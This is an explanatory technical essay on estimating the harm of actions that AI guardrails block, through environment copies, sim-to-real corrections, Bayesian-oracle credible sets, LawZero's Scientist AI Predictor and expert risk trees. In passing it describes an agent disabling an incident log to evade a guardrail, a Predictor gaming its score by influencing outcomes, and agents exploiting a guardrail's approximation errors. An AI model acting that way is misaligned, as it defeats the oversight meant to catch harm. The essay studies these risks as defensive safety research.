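A copy of an environment can appear identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an agent environment at 24 points. A fixed rule chose the actions, and tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The saved states had the same hash (a fingerprint calculated from the contents) as the originals, but when restored with the same random seed, they diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one.

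The snapshot had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the live run. Only a comparison with a separate run revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state agreed with each other.

An operator can estimate harm probabilities from copies that don't reproduce the live run exactly, as long as the copies' outcomes have the right distribution. In this experiment, the divergences never changed the final grade. The runs also have to be independent. Five copies that share a random seed give the same outcome five times, so an operator who counted them as five observations would be overconfident.

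The more serious omissions are people and outside systems. A copy contains the agent's files and programs but not the bank that processes its payments or the colleague who reads its emails, so something has to stand in for them. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the agent's memory and the database behind its tools, then has a simulated user continue the conversation in each branch. If a blocked action would have sent a customer list to a stranger, the copy can show that the message left the outbox but not what the stranger would have done with the list.

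### Learned world models

A learned world model can fill in those missing parts using patterns in recorded data. It may predict video frames, a person's replies or descriptions of a screen. It can cover situations for which there are no written rules and no system to copy. Badithela and colleagues note that video models may also be quicker to set up, since a sentence or a picture can be enough to create a scene.

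However, a learned model is only an approximation. Badithela and colleagues warn that video models still hallucinate and have trouble with real-world dynamics. Training data logged with a guardrail in place also contain few examples of the actions the guardrail blocked, which are the ones the operator wants to simulate. Using the same model to supply both the prediction and the outcome also risks circularity, which a later section discusses.

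The three kinds often occur together. An agent's sandbox might be an exact copy, with a language model playing the user and a hand-written program playing the bank. The simulated harm rate is only as accurate as the part that determines whether the action does harm. That part is the copy when the agent deletes a file, and the model of a person when it leaks a customer list.

### Assuming a bound on the gap

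The simplest way to turn a simulated result into a claim about the world is to assume a limit on how far the real rate of harm can exceed the simulated rate. If 2% of simulated actions cause harm and the real rate is at most 3 percentage points higher, the real rate is at most 5%. Running more simulations makes the 2% estimate more precise but provides no evidence about the 3-point limit. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager published a method of this kind for robots in 2024. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that the result is valid only if the assumed limit is right, and that a more cautious limit directly widens the resulting range.

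A single number is also crude, because a simulator may be accurate in some situations and poor in others. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead bound the gap separately for each state x and control input u. If f(x, u) is the next state according to a simple mathematical model and f̂(x, u, w) is the next state in a detailed simulator with random noise w, they look for a function γ such that

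|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for each component of the state, where E is the average over the noise. They cover the space of states with closely spaced points and run the simulator many times from each one with each input. An optimisation program then finds a small γ that lies above all the measured gaps. Finally, they add margins for the states between the points and for the error in estimating averages from a finite number of runs. This requires the noise to have bounded variance and the outcomes to change only gradually from one state to the next.

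In one test, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the team's earlier method, which ignored randomness, caused 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while there were none with the new gap function. The theoretical guarantee holds with a probability of about 96% and covers only the robot's average path, so the absence of collisions in individual runs goes beyond what was guaranteed.

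But this gap is between two models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and they use no real trials, so the experiment can't show an improvement over real trials alone. To measure the gap for the wheeled robot, they ran the simulator 1,000 times for every combination of state and input. This took 8.7 hours of computing and would be impractical with a physical robot. They leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

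### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues estimate the average gap instead of assuming it. Their method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference with a simulator in place of a judge. The team runs many trials in simulation, selects a few of them at random, and repeats those in the world with the same objects in the same positions. The estimate has the same form as the corrected rate for a judge:

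corrected mean = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a delivery robot drops 10% of its parcels in 10,000 simulated deliveries. The team repeats 100 of these deliveries with the real robot, which drops 13 parcels. In the simulated versions of the same 100 deliveries, it drops 8. The real rate is 5 percentage points higher, so the corrected rate is 10% + 5% = 15%. The 100 real deliveries alone would have given 13%, but they were slightly easier than average, as shown by their simulated drop rate of 8% compared with 10% overall.

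The correction also makes the estimate more precise. If the 8 drops in the simulator are all among the real robot's 13, the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points, compared with ±6.6 points using the real deliveries alone. Reaching ±4.3 points without the simulator would take about 230 real deliveries.

SureSim needs real trials that are a random sample of the situations of interest, a matching simulated trial for each one, and a score with known limits. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors widen the interval without making it invalid. The team tested SureSim on two robot-arm controllers, one trained for a single task and one a general-purpose model called π0 that they had adapted to several tasks. SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to produce a similarly tight interval. In another example, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to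 help.

A saving of a quarter is useful but modest. Running many simulated trials removes nearly all the uncertainty in the simulated mean, but not the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the number of real trials.

### Why a stable gap can matter more than a small one

Suppose the team tries a second simulator, which drops 13 parcels in the same 100 deliveries. The real robot also dropped 13, so the average gap is zero. But only 3 of the simulated drops are in deliveries where the real robot dropped its parcel, so the simulator missed 10 real drops and added 10 that didn't happen. After correction, the interval is about ±8.8 points, which is wider than with no simulator. The first simulator was much more useful despite its gap of 5 points, because its errors were fewer and all in the same direction.

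The correction removes the average gap between simulated and real results, whatever its size, but leaves the variation around that average. Chen and Weng conclude that the best simulator for SureSim would be one whose gap is the same in every trial. If a simulator's stopping distances were always exactly 20 cm too short, and the team knew that the error was constant, a single paired trial would be enough to correct them perfectly. A simulator that is right on average but sometimes 30 cm too long and sometimes 30 cm too short would need many pairs.

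For yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, the gap in an individual case can only be −1, 0 or 1, so an average gap of 5 points can't be the same in every case. It varies least from case to case when all the errors go in the same direction, as with the first simulator.

### Betting on real trials

Pairing is impossible when nobody can recreate the real situation closely enough in the simulator. For such cases, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose using a bank of different simulators to decide how much weight to give each real trial. The idea comes partly from robot training, where engineers get good results by deliberately varying the simulator. They think a "wrong but informative" simulator can be more useful than a close imitation of reality. They prove that unequal weights beat a simple average of the real trials when the reduction in variance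 exceeds the square of the bias they introduce.

Chen and Weng turn this idea into a method for calculating intervals, which they call certificates. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that μ is wrong. Before each real trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ)

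If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every μ for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining rates form a 95% interval.

For example, suppose the candidate failure rate is 50% and the gambler expects fewer failures. With a cautious stake of λ = −1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so the wealth passes 20 after eight successes in a row. With a bold stake of λ = −1.8, each success multiplies it by 1.9 and five in a row are enough, but a single failure removes 90% of the wealth.

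Each simulator predicts a mean and variance, which the method uses to set the size of the gambler's bets, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the real trials well so far. If the simulators are bad, the gambler bets poorly and the interval stays wide, but it is still valid because only real outcomes change the gambler's wealth. The team can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any time. The main assumptions are that the real trials are independent draws from the same distribution and that the score has known limits.

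Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following joystick commands, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a four-legged robot that a pendulum knocked off balance. The method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, classic and recent. They were 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials and 10% narrower with at most 10. These comparisons leave out SureSim, which the team could apply only to the humanoid.

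The results are good evidence for betting with a wide range of guesses, but weaker evidence for building detailed simulators. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions unrelated to the robot. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator narrowed the interval faster at the beginning, but did about as well overall as much larger banks of artificial distributions.

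The gambler learns only from real trials, so the method can't narrow the range for a category that the guardrail always blocks, however good the simulators are.

### How the gap varies between situations

For blocked actions, an operator needs to know how wrong the simulator might be in a new situation, not just on average. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate this from situations in which both real and simulated outcomes are available:

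1. For each situation, calculate a range for the true outcome rate, using the real outcomes.
2. Find the largest gap between the simulated rate and any value in that range.
3. Sort these worst-case gaps from smallest to largest.
4. To find a limit that holds in 90% of situations, read off the gap slightly above the 90% point of the list.

The last step needs the extra allowance because some ranges from the first step will miss the truth. If the ranges contain the truth 87% of the time on average, the limit for 90% of situations is at the 91.3% point (0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13).

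The team used the method to test how well language models simulate people, the weakest part of a copied software environment. They gave four models 235 questions from the World Values Survey and compared 200 simulated answers per question with up to 500 human ones. The gaps between simulated and human answers were most consistent for GPT-4o, with GPT-5 mini close behind, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger gaps on their worst questions. All four models beat random answers on more than 80% of the questions but did badly on the hardest ones. A simple method that copied the human answers to similar questions did well on most questions, which suggests that the language models added little there.

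The method makes no assumption about how the simulator works, but it requires a lot of real data. With 235 questions, the guarantee is about 10 percentage points weaker than its nominal level. With only 50 human answers per question, the method greatly overestimated the gaps, though its estimates were closer with 500 or more. Lin and colleagues aim to describe the simulator's errors rather than to estimate a single average more precisely, so they don't measure a gain over using real trials alone.

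An operator must also observe the real outcome of each situation more than once. If each action in a set happened once and half of them caused harm, the operator can't tell from the records whether every action had a 50% chance of causing harm or half were certain to cause it and the rest certain not to. An agent's actions rarely recur in identical circumstances, so the operator would have to pool similar ones, as Lin and colleagues suggest for sparse data. The result then describes the simulator's accuracy for the group, not for any individual action.

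The limit applies to a new situation only if that situation comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and SureSim's correction has a similar requirement. Blocked actions don't meet these requirements, just as they don't meet the exchangeability condition of ordinary conformal prediction.

In the example at the start of this section, the copies gave a harm rate of 22.5% for the 400 blocked actions (90 in 400). Suppose the operator also runs the 9,600 executed actions in copies and finds harm in 0.6%, while the log records harm in 0.7%. Correcting for this average gap of 0.1 points raises the rate for the blocked actions to 22.6%. But suppose another 100 blocked actions would have harmed someone only after a message reached a person outside the copied environment. The true rate would then be 47.5%. If the executed actions seldom involve such messages, comparing the simulated and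 logged outcomes of all 9,600 would not reveal the error.

Stability also matters because the operator measures the gap between simulated and real harm on executed actions and applies it to blocked ones. Even a large gap does no damage if it is the same for both groups, but a small gap among executed actions is of little use if blocked actions do harm in a different way. There is a good argument that the gap carries over for deleted files, since the copy runs the same code in both cases. The operator would need some other reason to believe it carries over for harm that depends on how people react.

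## Inferring harm from theories instead of harm labels

People can test a theory of how an action causes harm against the outcomes of other actions. Suppose a guardrail has always blocked an agent from deleting a company's shared folders. The operator thinks two theories about the backup system are equally likely. The archive theory is that the backup keeps old versions of files. The mirror theory is that it copies every change immediately, so a deletion destroys both copies. The old version of an edited file would be missing from the backup 90% of the time under the mirror theory and, because of occasional clean-ups, 30% of the time under the archive theory.

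The operator looks for the old versions of two edited files and finds neither. Each missing version triples the odds of the mirror theory, so the theory's probability rises from 50% to 90%. If deleting a folder has an 80% chance of causing permanent loss under the mirror theory and 2% under the archive theory, the estimated chance of harm rises from 41% to about 72%. The operator reaches this estimate from two harmless edits, without anyone deleting a folder.

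*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that infers harm from theories instead of harm labels. Harm labels are scarce, but every observation is evidence for or against some theory, and a theory that explains the observations also predicts what a blocked action would do. For example, chemists know that mixing bleach and ammonia would be dangerous even in a kitchen where nobody has tried it. Developers therefore don't have to try the dangerous action or write a safety rule in advance. The guardrail assesses each action when the agent proposes it, so they also don't have to test every possible situation, which would be impossible.

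### Choosing a cautious theory

A theory here consists of a probability distribution over everything the system could observe and a probability of harm for each action in each situation. Each theory starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to the data, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm works well if most of them agree with the member who is right. If that member is in the minority, the average may be far too low. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but then one implausible theory could block everything. Their compromise is to pick the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and to use its harm probability.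 An invented example with three theories shows the difference:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The weighted average is 5.1% and the highest estimate is 90%. Theory B has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 30%. A guardrail that blocks actions with at least a 10% chance of harm would allow this one based on the weighted average but block it based on the cautious estimate.

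With enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that four conditions hold. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, the true theory must be on a countable list of candidates, its prior weight must be above zero, and no two theories on the list may make identical predictions. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 1 as the data grow, so it eventually stays larger than any other theory's. From then on, another theory can have a larger product of posterior weight and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

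We can't tell from the theorem when that point comes. If theory C in the table is true, there isn't enough data yet to reach it, and the estimate of 30% is a third of the true figure. The time needed depends on how much the theories differ in their predictions of ordinary observations. A few more checks for old files would settle the question about the backup system, but theories that predict nearly the same observations can take a very long time to tell apart.

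### A bound for dependent data

An agent's observations aren't independent, because each action changes what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a different result, which relies on the true theory keeping some of its weight rather than ending up with the most weight.

On average, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight doesn't increase as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. For example, if the true theory's prior weight is 0.01, this number starts at 100. With δ = 0.05, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the true theory's weight stays above 0.0005 with at least 95% probability. The betting method for real robot trials uses the same mathematics.

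The guardrail uses this fact as follows:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability among the theories kept, which form a "credible set".

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the credible set contains the true theory at every step. When it does, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least the true one. For example, if the prior weight is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

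In the example with three theories, the harm estimate depends heavily on α. At α = 0.1, the set contains only theory A, and the estimate is 1%. At 0.05, it also contains B, and the estimate is 30%. At 0.01, it contains all three, and the estimate is 90%, so at the guaranteed value of 0.0005 the estimate is at least 90%. If the leading theory has a weight of 90%, as A does, a set with α = 0.0005 can contain up to 211 theories, and any one of them can block an action.

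Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs no credible set. The bound is the largest product in the table divided by δ times the prior weight of the truth. Here that is 0.024/0.0005 = 48, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Unlike the conformal guarantees, the credible-set bound holds for every action at every step simultaneously, so a planner can search through thousands of candidates without weakening it. But this is true only if the guardrail computes the posterior exactly. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.

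The bound also remains valid when the data contain nothing about the blocked actions. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about every allowed action and differ only on the blocked ones. Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If both are in the credible set, the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one. This is safe, but the estimate then depends on the prior, much as Manski's bounds on blocked actions depend on what people are willing to assume.

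### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and the system knows which ones. A hidden list determines which features pay, and the system starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and each payout includes random noise. The explosion threshold is about the average payout expected from the best arm. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent favours arms with high expected payouts, which are also the arms most likely to explode.

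The experiment directly tests whether harm can be inferred without harm labels, because the first explosion ends the episode and the guardrail has no example of harm to learn from. The guardrail estimates the danger of an arm, even one that nobody has pulled, from the harmless payouts of other arms.

The team ran 10,000 episodes and varied the harm probability above which a guardrail rejects an arm:

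| Guardrail's estimate of harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| Credible set, α close to 0 | Rejected almost every arm, with few explosions and little payout |
| Credible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Credible set, α close to 1 | Rarely rejected an arm, with frequent explosions |
| Single cautious theory | About as conservative as the credible set with a low α |
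| Posterior average | No explosions at strict rejection thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| True theory (known only to the experimenters) | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |

The last row shows that even a perfect estimate doesn't make a loose threshold safe. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is about 93%.

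The guardrail is overcautious at low α, which is a serious problem for the guarantee. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is most conservative. Intermediate values of α let the agent earn something but were not clearly better than taking the average.

In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random without rejections or explosions, and the team compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Overall, its estimates were too high more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. The good overall rate therefore hid errors on the arms that mattered most, just as good average coverage can hide missed harms.

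The conditions were favourable because the truth was certain to be among the theories, and with only 1,024 lists the posterior was easy to compute. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to limit overcaution. Otherwise, some simple theories could continue to classify safe actions as harmful no matter how much data arrived.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

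In the slot machine, harm is a known function of the payout. In other settings, something else has to connect the theories' predictions to harm. Bengio and colleagues require a process that produces information about harm, but leave building it to future work.

They do describe two forms it could take. The data may include observations of harm, which then affect the posterior like any others. Alternatively, a theory predicts the situation that would follow an action, and a separate procedure judges whether that situation is harmful. A language model could make this judgment, perhaps unreliably. If s′ stands for the next situation, the estimate for an action a in situation s is

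P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

with the sum running over every possible next situation. Nobody needs a label for the action itself, but somebody has to say which situations count as harmful.

The variable H might be 1 when harm has occurred in one theory, and 1 when someone has recorded harm in another. If the records are accurate and the two theories agree on everything else, they give every observation the same probability, so no amount of data can change the odds between them.

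If the recording process fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an action causes harm but the log shows none. If that result had a 90% chance under the "recorded" theory and only a 10% chance under the "occurred" theory, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards "recorded". A guardrail that relied on the "recorded" theory would not flag an agent that disables the incident log and then does damage.

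Bengio and colleagues use the credible set to deal with this. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both the "occurred" and "recorded" theories for as long as the recording has worked. If the "occurred" theory also treats tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This is a good defense against an agent that might attack a working log, but it doesn't help if the log was never reliable. If a company's operators notice only half of all harms, the "recorded" theory gains weight from the start, and the bound would apply to recorded harm.

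### When the true theory is missing

The bounds also require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, say a 70% chance of heads and a 30% chance. Each head multiplies the odds of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are almost 4,800 to 1 in favour of 70%. A fair coin produces a gap of at least 10 between heads and tails in over a third of runs of 100 tosses. As the tosses continue, the observer keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

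If the data are independent and one theory's predictions are closer to the truth overall than any other's, the posterior concentrates on that theory. The theory can still be badly wrong about a rare harm, because rare events have little effect on how close its predictions are on average.

One response is to consider far more theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any causal model that people could express in language, mathematics or computer code of any length. It assumes that at least one of these models is correct, because every known scientific model can be written as a program. A model's prior weight falls exponentially with the length of its description.

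This makes the assumption much more plausible, but it would make the credible-set bound very cautious. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior weight, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe (about 12 characters of text) has a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰. A 95% guarantee would then need α below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to include theories with almost no support from the data, and some of them would predict disaster from nearly any action.

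### Reports as evidence

The 2026 paper describes the Predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, a system that Bengio's Montreal nonprofit LawZero is developing. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it to approximate the posterior given a fixed dataset. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems.

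Before training, contextualization sorts every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that someone said or wrote something, along with the source and date. If an engineer's incident report reads "no data lost", the dataset records only that the engineer wrote those words. Whether any data was lost is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity. The Predictor infers its probability because the variable helps explain the observations.

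Harm can be treated as an unobserved variable, so a log entry of "no incident" is evidence about harm rather than a harm label. Suppose 10% of similar commands destroy data. Engineers report "no data lost" after 40% of the commands that destroy data and 95% of those that don't. Customers complain about missing files after 70% of the commands that destroy data and 5% of those that don't. If an engineer reports no loss but customers complain, and the two kinds of report are independent given whether data was destroyed, the probability that the command destroyed data is about 40%. A calibration table built from the engineers' reports would count the same command as harmless.

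This works only if the Predictor learns that "data was lost" is a claim about the data and not about what people would write. Its training must therefore consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why someone asserted it. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the factual reading because a single fact can explain many reports, measurements and paraphrases from different sources. They treat this as an assumption to test, and they don't yet have a finished algorithm for telling the two readings apart.

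Using many sources reduces the recording problem. If one log fails to record a harm, customers' complaints or a count of the files may reveal it. But if a harm leaves the same traces in every source as no harm, the data still can't separate whether harm occurred from whether it was recorded.

### Comparing an answer with no answer

The Scientist AI guardrail asks how much more likely harm becomes if the system releases an answer than if it withholds it. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

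increase in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If the increase reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. The formal rule compares that 30% with the chance of harm if no answer is given. If the chance without an answer is 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. If it is 29%, the increase is only about 0.05, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would release the answer.

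Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks of very bad outcomes. An increase in probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 raises the log-odds by 2.3, slightly more than an increase from 10% to 50% does.

The rule assumes that withholding is the safer option. But blocking an agent's action can also cause harm, for example if the action would have stopped a data leak. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a conservative default action, and that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

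This guardrail also differs from the 2024 bounds when theories disagree, because its Predictor approximates the posterior probability of harm, which is the weighted average over theories. In the example with theories A, B and C, that average is 5.1%, not 30% or 90%. The 2026 design sets a lower threshold to make up for errors in the estimate. It avoids much of the overcaution seen in the slot machine example, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

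### Learning from outcomes after deployment

If developers trained a predictor on the results of its own answers, it could improve its score by changing the world rather than by predicting it better. LawZero compares this to a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Similarly, a guardrail could easily reduce its measured error by blocking every action that it predicts poorly, because blocked actions have no outcomes to compare with its predictions.

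The Scientist AI proposal uses consequence-invariant training, which must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on what its answers lead to once people use them. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, including harmful ones, because its training scores such forecasts only against the posterior from a fixed dataset. Formally, swapping futures that follow from the same past and are equally likely under the prior must not change the training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour alone.

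Suppose developers train a Predictor on data up to June, and it gives a command a 2% chance of causing harm. The agent runs the command in July and destroys some files. The rule permits some uses of that outcome and forbids others:

| Use of the July outcome | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| Record it as an observation in a larger dataset and train a later Predictor on that dataset | Yes |
| Feed it back into the training run that produced the June Predictor | No |
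| Choose between saved versions of the June Predictor by their errors in July | No |
| Reward or penalise a Predictor for the harm that followed its answers | No |

The rule covers the Predictor's training, not the code around it. That code may block an answer because the Predictor forecasts harm, as long as the code follows explicit criteria that people have audited.

Developers therefore can't keep adjusting the deployed Predictor until it matches the outcomes seen since its release. They can check calibration on held-out original data, or wait and train a new Predictor on a dataset that includes the new outcomes. The new theories then have to explain the July loss along with the rest of the data. The enlarged dataset will still contain no outcomes for actions that the guardrail blocked. The 2026 framework models how observations enter the dataset, so a theory can account for the guardrail's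 choices, but the missing outcomes have to be inferred from other evidence.

### A guarantee relative to the posterior

The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The limit is the product of two numbers:

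P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Nobody can currently calculate either number for a real system.

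Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the mistakes may well be related. For example, a Predictor could make all 10,000 because it wrongly treats slow manipulation as harmless. Bengio and colleagues respond that such systematic errors should also be rare among Predictors with similar scores, and that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly push Predictors towards them. Researchers could disprove this by finding many dangerous Predictors in one such group, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

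Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases add, the total increase is 5. That turns a one in 10,000 chance into about 1.5%, even though every answer would have passed a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly.

Even the total risk in the theorem is a probability under the posterior. The paper states that its theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The result covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around it.

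Suppose the backup company closes any account that deletes more than 10,000 files in a day, and the dataset contains no evidence of this policy. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could assign a very low probability to a mass deletion causing permanent loss. The guardrail would allow the deletion, and the Predictor would count as safe under the theorem. An operator who worried about hidden policies could give more prior weight to theories that include them, but couldn't determine from these data how much weight those theories deserve.

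## Relying on expert judgement or declining to give a probability

If an operator can't estimate from data how likely a backup company is to close an account, they can still ask people who have worked for such a company. The nuclear industry uses experts' estimates for accidents that almost never happen, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. Others think that when no outcomes have been observed, a single probability of catastrophe implies more knowledge than anyone has, and that analysts should instead report how much they don't know.

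### Breaking a disaster into steps

Most people can't say how likely an agent is to permanently destroy a company's files, but they may be able to estimate the likelihood of each step that would lead to it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them likelihoods and severities.

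A fault tree works backwards from the harm. Suppose files are lost for good only if the agent deletes the wrong folder and the backup also fails. The backup fails if it copies the deletion or if the backup company closes the account. Logs show that the agent picks the wrong folder in 2% of deletions, and experts put the two backup failures at 10% and 5%. If the steps are independent, then

P(backup fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 14.5%

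P(permanent loss) = 0.02 × 0.145 = 0.29%

An event tree runs forwards from an event, such as the wrong deletion, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether the safeguard works.

The best argument for trees is that some of the steps happen often enough to have a record, so ordinary data can inform an estimate of a harm that nobody has seen. But the estimate is sensitive to how people draw the tree. If the company closes accounts because many files were deleted, the 5% might be 60% in those cases, and the estimated chance of permanent loss rises to 1.3%. If nobody thinks to include account closures, the estimate falls to 0.2%.

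*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a full procedure for AI misuse. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their answers. A computer fits a distribution to each revised answer and samples from the distributions many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

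Numbers are useful partly because regulators can set limits on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also easier to disprove than those that use words such as "significant". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the model.

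The same group applied the procedure to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine experts estimated AI's effect on one type, and language models playing experts produced estimates at a larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine risk models. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

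Cyberattacks are an easy case because they are common enough for analysts to use past incidents to estimate what the risk would be without AI. Catastrophes would be harder. The procedure omits a standard term that accounts for paths to harm nobody listed, and Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately.

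### Weighting experts by their record

Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their accuracy on calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside the expert's ranges, and an expert who misses eight gets a low calibration score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The two scores together determine the expert's weight (Hanea and Nane, *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*).

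The weights can matter a lot. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an account closure at 1% and another at 40%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 20.5%, and the chance of permanent loss from the tree is 0.57%. If the first expert did much better on the calibration questions and gets 90% of the weight, the combined estimate is 4.9%, and the chance of permanent loss is about half as high.

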